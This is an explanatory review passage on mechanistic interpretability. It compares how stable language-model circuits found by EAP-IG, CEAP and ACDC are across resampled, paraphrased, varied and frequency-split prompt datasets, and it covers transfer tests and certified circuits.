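A transfer test compares what the circuits do. The researcher measures the faithfulness on dataset B of a circuit found on dataset A, then compares it with that of the circuit found on B. In the example, the overlap of 0.6 doesn't show whether edges a and e matter. If neither does, each circuit should work on the other's prompts. If the model needs edge a for the first dataset, the second circuit will have low faithfulness on that dataset. The researcher has to run the test in both directions, because a circuit for a hard version of a task may work on an easy version but not vice versa.

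### New samples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable EAP-IG circuits are in GPT-2 small and two billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. They tested the models on IOI, the later-year task and subject–verb agreement, which requires choosing a verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

One of their methods was bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the existing dataset and puts each one back before the next draw, so the new dataset repeats some prompts and omits others. They also generated new prompts from the same templates and, for every task except subject–verb agreement, paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits, as well as the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The published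 averages for paraphrasing cover fewer tasks, so the last two columns use only the five combinations of model and task shared by all three rows.

| Change | Overlap, published | Error, published | Overlap, same five | Error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New prompts | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

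The gap between the first two rows is odd because bootstrap resampling is meant to imitate drawing a new sample. For IOI in the base Llama model, the average circuit error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new prompts. Random sampling is unlikely to produce such a large difference, so the two conditions probably differed in some other way, and the figure of 0.56 may reflect more than the effect of sampling.

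Many of the circuits were also very small and not very faithful. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one EAP-IG circuit for IOI had seven edges and disagreed with the full model on 69 percent of prompts. Replacing one edge in a circuit of that size lowers its overlap with the original to 6/8, or 0.75. Instability in such circuits is weak evidence that larger, more faithful ones are unstable too.

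Méloux and colleagues attribute part of the instability to variation in the edge scores. When they patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. A search averages these scores and applies a cutoff, so a small change in the average can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

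Some edges do recur, however. Across 330 circuits for the later-year task, found with different samples and search settings, only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges appeared at all, and seven appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small met this standard, with every sample giving the same circuit.

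Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the instability with a new scoring rule, conductance-based EAP (CEAP). EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. CEAP instead multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step, then adds the results:

CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient at the step × change in the activation during the step)

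For example, suppose the path has two steps. The activation rises by 0.9 in the first, where each unit of increase adds 2 to the metric, and by 0.1 in the second, where an increase adds nothing. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient, also 1, and gets 1. CEAP gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, which is the activation's actual contribution.

Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is the sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives a higher absolute score to the branch whose patching has the larger effect, whereas EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. They also ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. This comparison kept each template separate, so it doesn't show how stable CEAP is on a mixture of templates.

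### New wordings

Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of Méloux and colleagues' study as evidence that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits. The averages in the 2026 version don't fit that description well, since paraphrased prompts gave more consistent circuits than bootstrap samples did.

Wu and colleagues' own evidence is stronger. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. The circuits for IOI also depended on the template.

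Some of these templates differ in more than wording. The verb after "The book from the shelves" must agree with the first noun, "book", while the verb after "The books that the reader" must agree with the second, "reader". A model has to find the relevant noun in a different place, so one would expect the circuits to differ somewhat. By the definitions above, these templates are closer to variants than to paraphrases. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Méloux and colleagues, who didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

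Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express it in countless ways. But countless templates could share a small number of circuits, as the two groups for subject–verb agreement suggest. Wu and colleagues' main evidence is about how much circuits overlap, which can't show whether a circuit from one template would work on another. They do describe one case where a circuit failed to transfer. They patched a circuit taken from one prompt to encourage a plural verb on another, but the model favoured a singular verb.

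They also tested whether models with fewer nonzero weights would use the same circuit for every template. In these models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The overlap may therefore have increased because the model reuses components for unrelated tasks, not because it uses a single method for each task.

Franco and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about IOI using a method that traces information through the model in a single pass, without patching. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Franco's group found the circuits for individual prompts form recurring "prompt families" in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The same head could carry different internal signals in different templates while still copying the name. Franco and colleagues propose studying circuits for templates instead of whole tasks. They did not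 test how well a circuit from one family works on another.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit on each prompt separately and found scores as extreme as those of circuits found by averaging over many prompts. Averaging is therefore not the only possible cause of a very bad score on a single prompt. They measured the distance between the faithfulness score and 1. For one prompt about subject–verb agreement, the distance was 0.267 with 31 edges but reached about 80 when they allowed more edges.

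The worst scores came from prompts where the full model had only a weak preference, which makes the score's denominator small. The actual gap between the circuit's output and the model's tended to be smaller on those prompts.

Wu and colleagues also explain why circuits of the same size capture a smaller share of the behaviour on prompts where the model's preference is weak. When the preference is strong, the most important edges contribute much more than usual, while the minor edges contribute only slightly more. When it is weak, the minor edges account for a larger share of the total, so a circuit of the top edges leaves more out.

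### New variants of a task

Rai and colleagues ran the largest set of transfer tests. They made 32 variants of four tasks, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. For IOI, they changed the order of the names, added a third person, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which lettered box and must name the contents of one box. For this task, they changed the number of objects or the position of the right answer in the list. They also changed the wording and length of addition problems.

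The sequence-completion variants are close to the usual induction test, with names as tokens. In the simplest, a list of five names appears twice and then starts again:

David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam

The answer is "Rachel", which followed "Sam" both times. In the harder versions, two different names follow "Sam", so the model must match the last two or three names to choose between them.

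For each pair of variants, Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits containing 5 percent of the model's edges. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall in faithfulness was larger than expected from a different selection of test prompts. The table combines the results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out tasks a model did badly on.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
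|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer in both directions, 16 in one direction and 4 in neither.

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that a model handles two variants differently. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret because the circuit that transfers might contain everything needed for the other variant, or the model might handle the two variants with different mechanisms that share some parts. In Qwen, the circuit for finding the first object in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about the first object, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

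Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer in either direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both, so a researcher could not have used overlap alone to distinguish one-way from two-way transfer.

In all nine sequence-completion pairs, the circuits transferred both ways, which suggests that similar connections handle one-name and longer matches. That fits the earlier finding that induction heads respond to several matching tokens as well as one. But these results come from only three variants, each tested in three models, and all the prompts are short lists of names. They don't show whether a circuit found on random tokens would work on web text.

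### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues also ran searches on datasets split evenly between two tasks. The table gives the results for addition and entity binding in Llama.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits nearly fail on each other's task, so the model seems to handle the tasks differently. But the search on the mixture returned one circuit that was faithful to both. Of its edges, 28 percent were in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 percent in neither. The search had combined parts of two mechanisms, and the faithfulness scores did not show this. The same could happen within one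 task if some of its prompts need a different mechanism.

These percentages also show that two circuits of this size can be equally faithful on a task while sharing less than half their edges. All three circuits have about the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit includes only about 43 percent of the addition circuit, yet it was just as faithful on addition.

To avoid such mixtures, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also clearly specialised in different variants. On the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random, so it seems useful mainly when the mechanisms differ greatly.

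### Copying common and rare words

Niu and colleagues found that models copy rare tokens less accurately than common ones, but accuracy alone couldn't show whether models use a different mechanism for rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated this by comparing circuits for the same Literal Sequence Copying task. They sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in Pythia's training text. Each band had 703 words, with matching lengths and no capitals. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

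Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on three samples for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Every prompt had a five-word pattern before the target and a gap of ten words. In the corrupted prompts, random words from the same band replaced the pattern's second appearance.

The first two columns of numbers below show the overlap between circuits found on different samples from the same band, and between circuits from different bands. The last two show the accuracy, in percent, of circuits from the two rarer bands on the two more common ones, and the reverse.

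| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rare to common | Common to rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1 | 29.3 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8 | 86.1 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5 | 91.7 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5 | 83.4 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1 | 71.7 |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but by at most 0.032. Two circuits from the same band could still differ greatly. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples in a band. Yet the circuits worked almost equally well on one another's samples, where their accuracy was on average between 99.0 and 101.7 percent of the original.

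Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what the apparently specialised edges do by adding them to a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone gave the right answer on about 12 percent of prompts. Adding the edges found in only one band raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. The apparently specialised edges therefore helped almost as much with words from other bands. In the other models, the benefit to other bands was 81 to 96 percent of the benefit to the edges' own band.

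They call this mismatch "phantom specialization". They attribute it to a model having several routes for the same information, with small differences in the prompts affecting which ones ACDC keeps. In the four larger models, adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions to the strict core recovered at least 99 percent of the accuracy that the strict core had lost. The strict core contained a high proportion of previous-token heads. In Pythia-1.4B, it included all 25 heads whose attention followed the induction pattern on this task. The results therefore suggest that the models use one copying mechanism, which works less reliably on rare words, rather than separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

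However, the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on common words were right on only 71.7 percent of prompts with rarer words, although the full model was right on more than 92 percent in every frequency band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits' size, because circuits for rare words keep more edges, including most of those needed for common words. In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and circuits for common nouns transferred better in four of the five models.

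The small advantage of each band's edges on their own band may also be real. It was statistically significant when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were averages. Yet with averages in Pythia-1.4B, the edges helped other bands only 66 percent as much as their own, down from 97 percent, so the test may just have had too few results to detect a difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated the comparison with EAP-IG. In Pythia-1.4B, EAP-IG circuits the same size as the ACDC circuit were right on 2 percent of prompts, compared with 88 percent for ACDC. EAP-IG needed five times as many edges to reach 60 percent. Its strong results in *MIB* on IOI and multiple-choice questions evidently don't carry over to small circuits for copying.

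### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D, and the circuit includes only the edge from A to C. An edge-level test keeps the value that A sends to C and replaces the values it sends to B and D. A source-level test keeps all three values, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level tests or similar tests that keep whole components.

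The accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions depended heavily on the test. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 12 percent in the edge-level test and 97 percent in the source-level test, a gap of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the gap was 22 points. A researcher who used only the source-level test would wrongly conclude that the core was nearly complete, because that test restores the missing connections.

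The 85 points apply to a deliberately incomplete set of edges. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already averaged 88 percent accuracy in the edge-level test, so a source-level test could have added at most 12 points. The source-level test is most misleading when a circuit has the right components but lacks important connections between them.

### A check that the tests can find a difference

To check that the transfer test could fail when mechanisms differ, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two mechanisms. Each prompt contained one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from pairs of tokens memorised during training. In six trained models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components. The researchers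 then searched for circuits in these models as they had in Pythia, and the circuits for the two rules differed in their edges and in what they did.

This positive control reproduces the contrast between induction and factual recall on a small scale. It shows that the tests can distinguish copying from memory when a model uses separate components for each, but not that they would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components, which may be the more common case in a large language model.

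### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the dataset. Their method works with any circuit search and has three steps:

1. They delete each prompt with a fixed probability, run the search on what remains, and repeat this many times.
2. They keep an edge if it appears in more than a chosen share of the runs, and reject it if it is absent from more than that share.
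3. They make no decision about the remaining edges and leave them out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers r edits to the dataset, each of which adds, deletes or replaces one prompt:

r = log(1.5 − t) / log(p), rounded down

Here t is the required share of runs and p is the probability of deleting a prompt. If t is 0.95 and p is 0.9, r is 5. An edited prompt can affect a run only if that run kept it. A run deletes all five edited prompts with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the edits can affect at most 41 percent of runs. An edge that appeared in 95 percent of runs would still appear in at least 54 percent, a majority.

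Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small for IOI, a harder version of IOI and the later-year task. The certified circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

But the guarantee covers at most six edits when p is 0.9 and at most one when p is 0.5, however strict the threshold. The method is a principled way to discard edges that depend on a few examples. A new sample, wording or variant usually replaces every prompt, so researchers still need transfer tests to find out whether the circuit works on different prompts.

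### Across training and model size

Researchers can also keep the task fixed and change the model. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for IOI and for naming the next item in a series over 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, the algorithm remained stable while its individual components changed.

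Models of different sizes have different heads and edges, so Jaccard overlap can't compare their circuits directly, and Tigges and colleagues had to compare the roles of heads instead. Their result is compatible with the low overlap in later studies, because one head can take over another's role. But they studied whole heads and didn't test whether the parts that changed mattered, so their evidence supports a claim about the general algorithm more than one about particular connections.

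### Where the results conflict

| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| New sample, copying | 0.39 to 0.80 | Nearly complete |
| Bootstrap sample, three tasks | 0.56 on average | Not tested |
| Paraphrase, IOI and later year | 0.80 on average | Not tested |
| New template, subject–verb agreement, one prompt at a time | Near zero between two groups | One reported failure |
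| New variant, four tasks | Medians of 0.45 to 0.55 | Both ways in 43 of 136 pairs |
| Rarer or more common words, copying | 0.37 to 0.76 | Broad, but weaker from common to rare |

The papers disagree most sharply about whether different circuits mean different algorithms. Wu and colleagues infer that models use redundant algorithms for different templates. That inference needs support from transfer tests, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with low overlap that performed the same function. Their result doesn't refute the inference, though, because they changed only the prompt's words and kept its structure. Rai and colleagues changed the structure, and most of their circuits failed to transfer in at least one direction.

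The two sets of transfer results largely agree on copying. All the sequence-completion circuits transferred in both directions, and most of the Literal Sequence Copying circuits worked well across bands. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, the common-word circuits in Pythia-1.4B might have counted as failing to transfer in one direction.

A transfer test is stronger evidence than overlap, but success doesn't prove that the model uses one mechanism on both datasets. The circuit found on addition and entity binding together worked on both tasks, although it combined parts of two mechanisms. Transfer is more convincing when the circuits were found on separate datasets, especially if they are small and the researchers use an edge-level test. A circuit can also fail on prompts that the full model handles in the same way, because the model may have two routes to the answer and each search may keep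 a different one.

None of these papers tests factual recall with prompts like those in CounterFact. The memorised pairs in the positive control come closest, but they are arbitrary tokens in small models. ParaRel already has several wordings for each relation, so researchers could find a circuit with one wording and test it with another. They could also find a circuit for capitals and test it on another relation, such as the language spoken in a country. They would need to use different facts for finding and testing the circuits, since many CounterFact records share the same answer. They would also need to keep the corruption the same, because when Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts with random noise, as in causal tracing, changing the amount of noise changed the circuit.
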